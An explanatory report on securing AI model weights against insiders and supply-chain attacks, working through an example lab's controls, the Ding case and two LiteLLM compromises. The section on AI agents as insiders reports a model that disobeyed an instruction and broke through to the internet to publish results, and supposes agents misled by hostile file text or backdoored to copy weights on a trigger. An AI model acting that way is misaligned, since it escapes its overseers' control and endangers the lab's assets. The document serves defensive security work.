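| Two-factor authentication and checks on each device | He used his own account and his company laptop |
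| Monitoring of certain data transfers | Converting notes to PDFs helped him avoid immediate detection |
| Comparison of badge records with login locations | A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China |
| A ban on outside work in the same business | He did not report it |
| A signed statement that he had deleted the files | It was false |

Authentication and access restrictions worked as designed but gave no protection against Ding. The main failure was in detection. Google had recorded the uploads, and found the records when it later searched his history, but nobody recognised them at the time. In the example lab's detection formula, the chance that the uploads were recorded was high, but the chance that anyone recognised them was close to zero for more than a year. Google missed a second opportunity after the December upload, when it asked Ding what he had taken but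 did not find the earlier files until three weeks later.

According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, so a careful insider with professional help could probably do at least as well.

The original charges against Ding concerned designs and specifications for Google's TPUs (its own AI chips), its systems of GPUs (the more common kind of AI chip) and the software that assigns work to them. He did not steal model weights, and documents like these are tiny compared with a 2 TB checkpoint, which nobody could paste into a notes application. An engineer on path B would have to make a far more conspicuous transfer, so the case provides little evidence about the lab's limits on outgoing data. A decryption key,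 however, is short enough to paste into a note.

Ding also doesn't fit neatly into the team's table. He seems to have wanted his own business, and his first upload came about three weeks before the emails from Rongshu, although talks could have begun earlier. The court had to decide whom he meant to benefit, but a lab has to stop the copying whatever the motive. The team therefore adds personal gain to the entry for disgruntled employees and applies the same controls.

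### Fewer people with less access

RAND calls reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights a critical part of its SL3 defences against insiders. The example lab estimated a 30% chance that an outside group could recruit at least one of its 25 training engineers. If every engineer is equally likely to agree and they decide independently, each has about a 1.4% chance of agreeing (1 − 0.986²⁵ ≈ 30%). With only eight engineers, the group's chance of recruiting one would fall to about 11% (1 − 0.986⁸), and path B's chance would fall from 27% to about 10%.

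That is probably too optimistic, because the recruiters could spend more time and money on each of the eight, and the eight might include the person with the largest debts. The lab should also check that the other 17 have lost their access. Their names may still be in an old group that has access to the checkpoint store, so the evidence for a high score is a list, taken from the store itself, of everyone who can read the files.

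Most of these engineers only need to start a training run, monitor it and restart it after a fault. The lab can give them a program for this without giving them access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues go further and prohibit interactive coding inside their Weight Enclaves, which run only tested and signed software. An insider would then have to get an export of the weights past other people's checks instead of typing a command.

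For the remaining cases, such as repairing a damaged checkpoint, the lab grants access to one file for two hours. This limit helps most against an outsider who steals an engineer's account, because the stolen credentials usually give no access to files. A malicious engineer can wait for a real fault or invent one, but the request still leaves a record with a name, a time and a reason that colleagues can check.

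### Two-person approval

The lab's key-management service releases a checkpoint's key to an engineer only if a second person approves. The lab scored this control 0.7 against the outsiders on path A. A lone insider knows which requests look routine and which colleague approves them without reading them, so the team lowers the score to 0.6 on path B.

Two engineers who can approve each other's requests defeat the control completely, so it scores 0 against them. It also scores 0 against an engineer who administers the approval system and can switch the rule off.

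The lab can close both gaps. It can have the service pick the approver at random from ten people, so a colluding pair has a one-in-ten chance that the accomplice is chosen. Otherwise the pair has to fool an honest approver, as a lone insider would. The pair's chance of getting through is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, for a score of 0.54. The lab can also require the same kind of approval for any change to the rule, which puts the administrator in the lone insider's position.

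Suppose that 75% of successful recruitments give the attacker one ordinary engineer, 15% give two who collude and 10% give one who can change the rule. The scores and the resulting chance for path B are:

| Insider | Original rule | Gaps closed | Gaps closed, and approvers stop 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Two colluding engineers | 0 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An engineer who can change the rule | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
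| Chance of success on path B | 15% | 11% | 3% |

If the lab improved the approvers but left the gaps open, path B would still have a 9% chance of success. The lab needs to improve the approvers and close the gaps, and the first is harder. Approvers need to know what a request is for, have time to ask questions and be free to refuse a senior colleague. The team can test them by sending plausible but unnecessary requests and counting the refusals.

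If a requester can see which approver was randomly chosen, they can withdraw the request and try again, which gives them a 41% chance of getting an accomplice as approver within five attempts. The service therefore keeps the same approver when someone resubmits a request.

The SL5 draft reprints NIST's guidance on this control, which suggests rotating the approvers' duties to make collusion harder. The draft adds that at least one approver must hold the highest staff level it defines. It suggests enforcing the control with either an approval workflow in software or a cryptographic secret split so that neither person can use it alone. The split secret protects better against an administrator, who can change the workflow's settings but can't create the missing half of the secret.

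### Logs that insiders cannot change

An engineer who can edit the logs can remove the evidence that weights were copied, and administrators may have edit access by default. The example lab sends each record immediately to a separate store, where programs can add entries but not change or delete them. The people who run this store have no access to weights. RAND's SL4 list goes further, with hardware protection for the monitoring logs and a system that searches them for anomalies.

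Even a perfect log would not have caught Ding earlier unless someone had read it. RAND's SL3 list includes continuous manual monitoring of sensitive interactions and automatic searches for unusual ones. The lab starts with a few rules for the checkpoint store, such as an alert whenever someone reads a complete checkpoint outside a scheduled job. After any confirmed violation, the security team searches the person's whole history the same day and suspends their access to weights in the meantime.

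The lab tests the traceability of its logs by having a trusted employee with an engineer's normal access rights copy a dummy checkpoint and then try to erase the traces. The logs get a high score if the record of the copy survives.

RAND also lists making employees aware that the lab monitors interactions with the weights. This awareness will deter some people who might otherwise have stolen them. The lab can't easily measure this effect because it never sees the thefts people decided not to attempt.

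### Vetting and the five staff levels

The SL5 draft assigns every position in the organisation one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), depending on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The duties add up from level to level:

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access, and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
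| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and their references | Giving notice of travel, following two-person approval |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special procedures for custodians, restrictions after they leave |

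The form resembles the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances, but the employer may use only sources legally open to private companies. Employers repeat the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and more often at higher levels, with checks every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the areas that hold protected information without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

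Several of these duties depend on employees being honest. Google already prohibited outside work in the same business and told staff to report remote work from abroad, but Ding did not report either of his companies. His main series of uploads lasted 346 days, so even on the 13-month schedule it could have started and ended between two checks.

Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. RAND's feasibility scores support their doubts. A top-priority state operation is very likely to succeed in planting a job candidate, because it can take years to prepare a convincing applicant. Attackers up to OC3 are unlikely to succeed, so the example lab uses vetting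 mostly to find undisclosed jobs and false claims in applications.

For now, the draft recommends relying less on trust. It describes two-person approval as particularly important because private vetting has limits. More government involvement might catch more planted candidates, but it would also give the state more influence over who may work on AI.

### What the controls cost

Suppose the lab's engineers need a checkpoint key 40 times a day and each approval takes half an hour. That would add 20 hours of waiting every day, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests. Most requests come from routine restarts, so the lab lets signed training programs obtain keys automatically and sends only unusual requests to a person. With two unusual requests a day, the total wait falls to one hour. The lab then has to apply the two-person rule to changes in the training software too, or an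 insider could add code there that exports the weights.

NIST warns organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person's approval when safety requires an immediate response. The example lab lets one person shut down a system or cut a connection, but requires more than one person to release a key. An employee could misuse this emergency power to interrupt the lab's work, but not to take the weights.

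How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on what the lab watches. NIST says that human-resources records can help because disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime, but that using them could raise significant privacy concerns. Very few of the many people who argue with their managers steal anything. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a plant, and vetting flags 80% of plants and 5% of honest applicants. Per 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 50 honest people and an average of 0.8 plants, so only about one flag in 63 would be correct. Checks on foreign contacts would also fall most heavily on immigrants, who make up much of the AI workforce. The lab therefore monitors operations on the weights closely and looks into someone's private life only when it has a specific reason.

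Whistleblowers have more to fear from monitoring than other staff do. An employee who believes the lab is hiding a dangerous test result may collect documents, contact outsiders and quarrel with managers, which a monitoring team could mistake for signs of theft. If staff think the security team will see their messages to a regulator, they may keep quiet. The lab would then lose a safeguard, because a colleague's report may be the only way to discover misuse by an executive who can overrule the security team.

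A whistleblower hardly ever needs a copy of the weights. The lab can therefore control access to the weights very strictly while restricting reports of wrongdoing much less. It gives staff a reporting channel that the security team can't read, and its confidentiality agreements expressly permit disclosures to regulators. For the few systems that hold weights, the protection is probably worth the delay and monitoring. Applying the same controls to every employee's email would cause far more of both and do little to make path B harder.

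### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with a lab's credentials has much in common with a new employee. It can read files, write code and start jobs, and it may do so faster than anyone can check. It may copy something because a person misuses it, because hostile text in a file misleads it, or because it pursues a task in a way nobody intended. For the threat model, the agent's access matters more than whether it has intentions in the human sense.

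OpenAI disclosed one such incident in July 2026, apparently at least ten weeks after it happened. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the company had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model broke through to the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. The model published test results rather than weights, but it disobeyed an instruction and got past a technical barrier, and a lab would rely on the same two kinds of control to protect its weights.

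Transformer also raises the possibility that a malicious employee could use an internal model to steal that model's weights. Researchers often test versions that lack the public model's safety training and would be less likely to refuse. A lone insider could then have a capable assistant with valid access, so the lab can't treat the human and AI attackers on its list as entirely separate.

Some of the controls in this section apply to AI agents with little change. Thiergart and colleagues write that defences against misaligned models overlap substantially with those against states, although their draft contains no measures specific to such models. Vetting and deterrence don't apply, because an agent has no references to check or career to protect. Tests before deployment are the nearest substitute, but a model may behave differently when it has real tools and a longer task.

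Two-person approval needs an extra rule when AI agents can make requests. If one copy of a model approves another copy's request, whatever misled the first could also mislead the second, and the check would fail as it does when two engineers collude. The example lab therefore accepts only a human approver for weight operations. It also withdraws the coding agents' right to read the 12 fine-tuned variants and gives them a service that returns only the models' answers. Until now, the agents have worked under the researchers' accounts, so nobody could tell from the logs whether a person or a program had opened a file. Each agent now gets its own account, with permissions that expire when its task ends.

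## Controls against supply-chain compromise

A software library on the training cluster can read the same files as the engineer who started the job, and the example lab has never interviewed the people who wrote it. In Path C, an attacker exploits this by getting a malicious change into such a library and using it to export the weights, without stealing a password or recruiting anyone at the lab.

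### What the lab takes from others

The lab depends on outsiders for much more than libraries:

| What the lab takes in | How it could help someone steal weights | How it could alter weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware (the chips' built-in software) | Exposes memory that holds decrypted weights | Changes calculations during training |
| Cloud services | Let the provider's staff, or an intruder there, read a server's memory | Load a different file |
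| Open-source libraries | Run with the training program's rights | Change the weights as the program saves them |
| Build tools | Add code to a program after its review | Add code that edits checkpoints |
| Contractors | Hold accounts or handle disks | Replace a file |
| Training data | Contain hidden instructions that mislead an AI agent | Teach the model a hidden behaviour |
| Outside models | Misuse the access they get as coding agents | Pass on flaws when the lab trains on their answers |

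The lab's threat model covers only theft and copying, and RAND's 2024 study also excludes model integrity. The team therefore lists the threats in the right-hand column separately, except for alterations that would help someone steal the weights.

In its first pass with STRIDE, the team treated all suppliers as one external entity. The usual mapping applies only spoofing and repudiation to external entities, so the team asked whether someone could pose as a supplier and whether a supplier could deny a delivery. It didn't ask what could go wrong inside a supplier's own systems, where an attacker can change a package before it reaches the lab. The team now models each critical supplier's release process separately and checks it against all six STRIDE categories. It can't see most of what happens there, so it has to ask the supplier about many of the threats.

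### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets applications switch between language models from different companies. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software.

The March attack began at another supplier, Aqua Security, whose Trivy scanner searches software for known flaws. Aqua disclosed an intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. Aqua said the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). On 19 March the attackers compromised Trivy. LiteLLM's build system always installed the latest version of the scanner without checking the file, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest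 victim*. Trivy exposed a publishing token, according to an advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026). On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that customers running its official container image (a package of a program and everything it needs) were unaffected, because the image locked each component to a specific version. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed about 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* notes that this figure is a reconstruction and needs independent verification.

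LiteLLM could have kept the malicious scanner out by pinning the scanner's version and checking the file. It could also have run the scan on a machine without access to the publishing token, which a scanner doesn't need.

LiteLLM then strengthened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company signed its container images and let only one account publish, from one specific office laptop. But in the week of the October attack, the company had temporarily widened publishing rights so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes.

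The October attacker got in with a master key to LiteLLM's internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM had accidentally published the key in May. It removed the file but didn't revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker then took a token from the tool that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

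According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), on 21 October the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it and a third to delete the records. The changed process took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. These details come from LiteLLM's first report of the attack, parts of which it later corrected. The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, but the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

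Revoking the key in May would have closed this route. The second approval was no obstacle, because the attacker controlled both accounts.

The attack inside LiteLLM's systems fits five of the six STRIDE categories. The exposed key was information disclosure, and using it to gain control of the repositories was elevation of privilege. The attacker then impersonated three engineers (spoofing), altered the release process (tampering) and deleted records (repudiation). A customer that checked only its own boundary would have seen a signed package arrive from its usual source.

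Neither attack is known to have reached any model weights. The malware searched for credentials, so at the example lab it might help an attacker on path A more than on path C. A hardware security key protects the login, but malware on a workstation can copy the token that the login creates. The team adds this token theft to its attack tree as a new branch.

Both criminals and states use this method. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has tied a surge in open-source supply-chain attacks to a North Korean group.

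### Inventories and pinned versions

The lab starts with a component inventory (often called a software bill of materials), which lists every component in a program, with its version. The lab's engineers chose 40 libraries, but the inventory shows that these bring in another 600. LiteLLM warned in March that people who had never chosen its tool might have it anyway, because AI agent frameworks install it. The inventory lets the team find every affected machine in minutes, but it scores 0 for prevention because it doesn't stop an attack.

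It also shows which components the lab could do without. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the French developer Mistral's package. LiteLLM was unaffected because its software contacts Mistral's service directly instead of through that package (LiteLLM, 2026).

Pinning means using one exact version of a component until someone deliberately changes it. A version number isn't enough, because an intruder can attach the same number to a different file. Trend Micro reports that in March the attackers redirected 76 of 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy in automated builds. The lab therefore pins each file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, so an altered file no longer matches.

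A pinned library also keeps its old flaws, so the lab eventually has to update it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai post that also promotes a competitor to LiteLLM, recommends a private mirror, which is an internal store that supplies only approved versions. The lab sets one up and waits seven days before approving any new version, a delay that would have kept out both malicious releases of LiteLLM.

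The week's wait works only if somebody else discovers the problem in that time. OpenNET's *Каталог PyPI внедрил новую систему проверки подлинности пакетов*, published in November 2024, describes "fabrice", a malicious package imitating the popular library "fabric", which had gone unnoticed on PyPI since 2021. Urgent security fixes can't wait a week, so two engineers review those changes by hand.

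### What a signature proves

To sign a package, the publisher's system calculates the package's hash and processes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the package hasn't changed since someone signed it with the secret key.

A valid signature does not prove that the right person used the key, that the build started from the right source code, or that the code is harmless. LiteLLM acknowledges that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

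The customer also has to know who owns the signing key. OpenNET reports that 1,069 keys had been used to sign PyPI packages since 2020 under an older system. Of these, 29% were missing from the major public key servers, and auditors could not confirm another 35%. In 2024, PyPI replaced that system with attestations, which are signed statements that link a file to a repository, a build process and an exact version of the source code.

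SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that grades how far a customer can trust such a record of a build, called its provenance:

| SLSA build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record exists |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the steps that the publisher writes |

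Level 3 makes it hard to forge a build record, but an attacker who can change the publisher's instructions doesn't need to forge one. The build service carries out the changed instructions and records them correctly. In October, the build records for LiteLLM's container image named the lookalike repository. A customer could have rejected the image by comparing that name with the expected one, character by character. The example lab uses a program for this comparison because people easily miss a difference as small as a hyphen.

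Mozilla.ai publishes its own tool only through an automated process that uses no stored tokens. This method would have helped against the token stolen in March, but Mozilla.ai overstates the protection when it claims that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". LiteLLM had adopted the same kind of publishing before October, when the attacker used developers' accounts to change the automated process itself.

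With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets an identical file, so the lab can rebuild a library from the public source and compare hashes. This check would have exposed the malicious code in both March and October. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the March code was absent from the public repository, and IT-Administrator reports that the code in the October version was absent from the official source.

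Many programs need extra work before they build reproducibly, because the build process inserts dates or file paths into the output. The lab also cannot rebuild a chip maker's software without the source code. And if an attacker persuades a library's maintainers to accept a malicious change, the source and the package will still match, so rebuilding the package will not reveal the change.

### Scoring path C

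The lab can also restrict what runs after it has accepted a package. Under allow-by-exception execution, a machine runs only the programs on an approved list. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft requires this in Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems that can read the weights, and requires signature checks even for the small programs that run on the AI chips. Allow-by-exception execution can block a second program that malware downloads, but not malicious code inside an approved library. The team counts this control as part of the outbound isolation it scores below.

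Before any controls, path C has a 30% chance of getting malicious code onto the training cluster and a 50% chance of exporting the weights from there, or 15% overall. To score a signature check, the team estimates how attackers would compromise a library:

| Method | Share of compromises | Share that a signature check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a package without access to the signing process | 30% | 90% |
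| Taking over the publisher's release process | 50% | 0% |
| Getting a malicious change into the source code | 20% | 0% |

The score is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which reduces the chance for path C from 15% to 0.15 × 0.73 ≈ 11%. If all attackers adapt by taking over release processes, the score falls to 0 and the chance returns to 15%.

The team then adds outbound isolation. The training cluster has no internet connection and can send data only to the lab's own workstations, at no more than 1 megabit per second. In the earlier calculation, that cap scored only 0.12 against a well-compressed copy. Here the malicious code also needs a foothold on a workstation and approved software to pass the data on, so the team scores the whole arrangement 0.8. Path C's chance of success falls to 0.11 × 0.2 = 2.2%.

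Isolation is the more dependable of the two controls because it works the same way however the malicious code got in. Even if the signature check stopped nothing, isolation would bring path C down to 3%. But the lab can't isolate its inference fleet this strictly, so the team separately scores the libraries that run there.

The 2.2% assumes that the two controls fail independently. In fact, the lab's build pipeline also delivers updates to the device that enforces the isolation. The team puts the chance that an attacker who gets malicious code past the signature check can also disable this device at 10%. By the common-cause formula, isolation then fails with a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28:

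| Controls on path C | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Signature check | 11% |
| Signature check and isolation, with updates from the same pipeline | 3.1% |
| Signature check and isolation, with separate updates | 2.2% |
| Rebuilding from source and isolation, with separate updates | 1.0% |

In the last row, a comparison against the lab's own rebuild replaces the signature check. The team estimates that this stops 85% of compromises of the first two types in the table of methods and none of the malicious source changes, for a score of 0.68. These percentages are guesses, and the two LiteLLM attacks are too few to check them against. The order of the rows is more reliable.

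### When layers share a supplier

If a lab buys three security products that all contain the same encryption library, one flaw in that library may compromise all three. Security products can also give attackers a way in, because a scanner added as another layer of defence gives its supplier a route to the lab's systems. A researcher quoted by ITPro noted that TeamPCP had recently targeted security tools, which often run close to valuable credentials.

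The team adds a column to its control list for each control's supplier and, where the inventory lists them, its components. If two controls on the same attack path share a supplier or component, the team estimates the chance that one compromise defeats both.

The SL5 draft responds directly to this problem by requiring two network encryptors from different suppliers on connections between sites, following the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The earlier estimate of a 0.01% chance that both fail assumed unrelated flaws, but different manufacturers may still use the same library. If there is a 0.2% chance that a shared component lets an attacker through both devices, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.21%, 21 times the earlier estimate. The lab should check which components each device contains as well as who made it.

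NIST warns that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings. Two devices in series also interrupt the connection if either breaks. If each is out of service 1% of the time, the link is down almost 2% of the time, and engineers may be tempted to bypass the devices. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for encryptors as an open question.

Their draft requires different suppliers only for these encryptors. For other components, it calls for supplier diversity where feasible and other protections where the market offers too little choice. Few companies make chips that can train a frontier model, and a lab that bought from two of them would have to write and check much of its software twice.

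### Hardware and supplier contracts

Firmware starts before any other software on a chip and controls the chip's other protections. An attacker who can change it can turn off memory isolation and falsify the chip's report of what it is running. The SL5 draft therefore requires AI chips to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and to check the signature with keys built into the hardware. This protects against changes made after manufacture, but not against an attacker who has taken over the manufacturer's signing process.

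An attacker who changes a chip during manufacture can bypass every protection that relies on it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterwards. Labs would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, to check that the rest of the server can't read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

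Sampling is better at detecting widespread tampering than a targeted attack. Suppose the lab inspects 100 of 5,000 chips, and the inspection always recognises tampering. If 500 chips are affected, the lab will almost certainly find at least one. If only ten are affected, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The lab can improve its odds by inspecting extra chips from deliveries that arrive late, come from a different factory or have damaged packaging.

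For suppliers, the draft relies on NIST's SP 800-161, a guide to managing supply-chain risk. The example lab turns the main requirements into five steps:

1. List every direct supplier, what it provides, which systems use it and how critical those systems are.
2. Assess all suppliers against the same criteria, and repeat the assessments.
3. Put security requirements in the contract and make the supplier pass them on to its subcontractors.
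4. Screen the suppliers' staff who can change critical components.
5. Buy hardware only from approved sellers and manufacturers, to keep out counterfeits.

The third step applies to the outside technician who takes away the lab's failed disks. The repair company's contract may forbid copying the data, but the technician may work for a subcontractor that never signed it. The lab extends the ban on copying to the subcontractor and encrypts the disks, so that protecting the data doesn't depend on the subcontractor's compliance.

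The lab requires suppliers to report a suspected intrusion within 24 hours. Notion waited 13 days to hear from Fireworks. A contract clause is weak evidence for a control score, because a supplier may not notice an intrusion or may decide not to report it. The lab gets better evidence from an exercise in which the supplier has to contact the right person at the lab on a Saturday night.

### Altered weights and poisoned data

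In its table of controls, RAND recommends checking the integrity of weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. At the example lab, the training program calculates a hash for each file as it saves a checkpoint, and a separate service signs the list of hashes. Before an inference server loads the weights, it recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. Hashing a 2 TB copy at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, and several machines can share the work.

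Checking the weights against the lab's signed list can reveal that someone replaced or edited them on the way to an inference site. It doesn't keep the weights secret, since a thief's copy would pass too. It also can't reveal a change made before the lab signed the list. If poisoned training data gave the model a hidden behaviour, the lab would sign the poisoned weights and every server would accept them.

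Thiergart and colleagues want labs to treat outside data much like outside software. New data would wait in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, while programs screen it for poisoning and other attacks. People would review everything the programs flag, or a sample of it. Labs would also record which version of the detector screened each dataset, so they could rescreen old data when detection improves.

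Screening 1 billion documents with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 1 million harmless documents for review. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the screening caught 95% of them, 50 would remain, and the lab might not know whether they were enough to influence the model. The draft states that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that better ones will require research breakthroughs.

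Testing the finished model has a similar limit. A hidden behaviour may appear only in response to a particular phrase or situation, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A clean result is therefore weak evidence against a trigger that nobody thought to test.

An outside model that a lab uses as a coding agent might work normally for months and then try to copy a checkpoint of the lab's weights when it reads a certain line in a file. The lab can't rule that out by inspecting the model, which is one reason to keep coding agents away from the weights. The lab also denies the agents decryption keys and runs the code they write on machines that hold neither weights nor keys.

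## Choosing controls: standard lists and priorities

The example lab's team has scored more controls than the lab can install in a year. The team could use its threat model to pick the controls that most reduce the chance of theft, or it could adopt a control baseline, a fixed list written by someone else, and install everything on it.

American baselines often draw on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues call the standard choice for high-security organisations. NIST sorts the catalogue into low, moderate and high baselines. For example, the low baseline requires an organisation to manage its user accounts, the moderate baseline adds automation of that work, and only the high baseline adds monitoring of accounts for unusual use. The high baseline contains 370 controls, according to *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an independent listing by myctrl.tools.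 An organisation picks its baseline by judging how much harm a failure would do, so it can choose without considering who might attack.

For unreleased weights, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or an approximate equivalent, and gives the high baseline as another option. The Cybersecurity Framework leaves each organisation to define its own security requirements, so two developers could both follow the profile, one with the high baseline's 370 controls and the other with a much shorter list of its own.

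### How RAND filled its 2024 lists

RAND started from what attackers can do. It collected possible measures from government guidance, academic work and its experts, then used its feasibility cut-off to assign each measure to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 (more than a 20% chance) on the vector it addresses. Bribery, for instance, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a programme against insider threats enters at SL3. Placing a spy in a job doesn't score above 1 until OC4, so measures that address only that vector can wait until SL4.

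When RAND and its experts revised the lists, they considered how measures interact and how much backup a system needs if some fail. The finished lists call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Because of these revisions, a reader can't always work out a measure's level from the scores. For example, social engineering passes the cut-off even for amateur attackers, but hardware security keys don't appear until SL2. The SL1 list has ordinary multifactor authentication, which slightly more advanced attackers can get around.

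A 20% cut-off separates an attack with a 19% chance of success from one with a 21% chance, yet groups the second with an attack that has a 90% chance. It also doesn't account for repeated attempts, which can make even an attack that scores 1 likely to succeed, or for how well a measure works and what it costs. A lab can use the rule to decide which attacks to worry about, but needs another method to decide where to spend its money.

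### The SL3 framework of August 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for protecting weights against organised cybercrime and insider threats. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53 and designed them for gradual adoption within six to 12 months. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 cut-off would give a similar number for OC3, since only eight or nine of the 38 vectors were within reach only of states.

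A developer starting from nothing would have to finish five to ten of these controls every week. No frontier developer starts from nothing, but some controls will take much longer than others. In 2024, RAND estimated that its priority measures would take one year, which already looks too optimistic for one of them, confidential computing. The new estimate could likewise be right for most of the 262 controls but too optimistic for the hardest few.

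In 2024 RAND wrote that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. It now describes SL3 as a "standardized framework", built from a catalogue that auditors already know. This matters to the example lab, which is aiming for SL3 and until August could only compare itself with a page of short labels, such as "insider threat program", and the descriptions behind them.

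### The case for a fixed list

General frameworks such as NIST's have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable when the main thing at stake is the organisation's own economic well-being, but a problem when a failure would affect society more broadly. This is its main argument for specific lists. Without a shared reference, two developers worried about the same attackers can reach very different conclusions about what they need.

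A fixed list also helps protect a lab against threats it has missed. The student teams in the first STRIDE study found only about a third of the threats they could have found, and nobody selects a control against a threat that isn't in the threat model. If the example lab had never thought about the technician who takes its failed disks away, a list that required encrypted disks would still have protected against him.

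A standard list is also easier to enforce. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a lab has hardware keys, but would need weeks to judge whether the lab's score of 0.8 for them is reasonable. RAND has studied how compliance regimes enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, to find ways to strengthen practice at AI developers. Any such regime for model weights would need requirements that outsiders can check.

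### The case for tailoring

RAND itself raises the main objection to standard lists, which is that an overly prescriptive list can draw an organisation's attention away from its own needs and towards the predefined requirements. A lab with 262 requirements to meet may spend a month on the last ten while a forgotten checkpoint remains on a researcher's drive.

Adding more controls doesn't necessarily help against the strongest attackers. The Cyber Committee of AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology, reports on organisations that had put a core baseline in place against less sophisticated threats. These organisations strongly asserted that adding more static controls was neither affordable nor effective against sophisticated threats, and they favoured combining the baseline with a defence that responds to actual threats in real time. This is testimony rather than measurement,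 but it fits the earlier calculation, in which a fourth control that shared the others' identity system hardly lowered the risk.

Some guidance keeps the standard list of controls but changes their order of priority. FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, has uniform baselines. Because resources are limited, its *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* proposes giving priority to the controls that work best against the most prevalent real-world threats. That makes sense for an agency's email, but prevalence may be the wrong guide for model weights, since a state operation that happens once in five years could do more harm than thousands of routine password thefts. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) instead matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life, and is not meant to replace compliance frameworks.

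The obvious danger of tailoring is that a lab will tailor away whatever is expensive. The US Department of Defense (2025) tries to prevent this in its guide for AI systems, which allows changes to a baseline but no skipped steps:

1. Categorise the system by the harm a failure would cause, and take the matching baseline.
2. Map the threats at each phase of the system's life to controls. The guide relies heavily on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue for this.
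3. Record every departure from the baseline in the system's security plan.
4. Have an authorising official decide on the basis of that record, and track each remaining risk until somebody closes it.

A private developer has no authorising official unless it appoints one. The example lab appoints a director who does not run research, because the head of research saves time whenever the lab leaves out a control.

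### Overlays

An overlay keeps an existing catalogue of controls and adds or changes only what a particular use requires. For example, the SL5 draft's rule on two-person approval is NIST's control plus a requirement about the approver's staff level. The lab gets a broad list that many people have tested, and the changes show where protecting weights requires something different.

Thiergart and colleagues chose this form partly because organisations that already use NIST's controls can adopt it easily. They also wanted readers to see the "diff", a programmer's word for the differences between two versions of a file.

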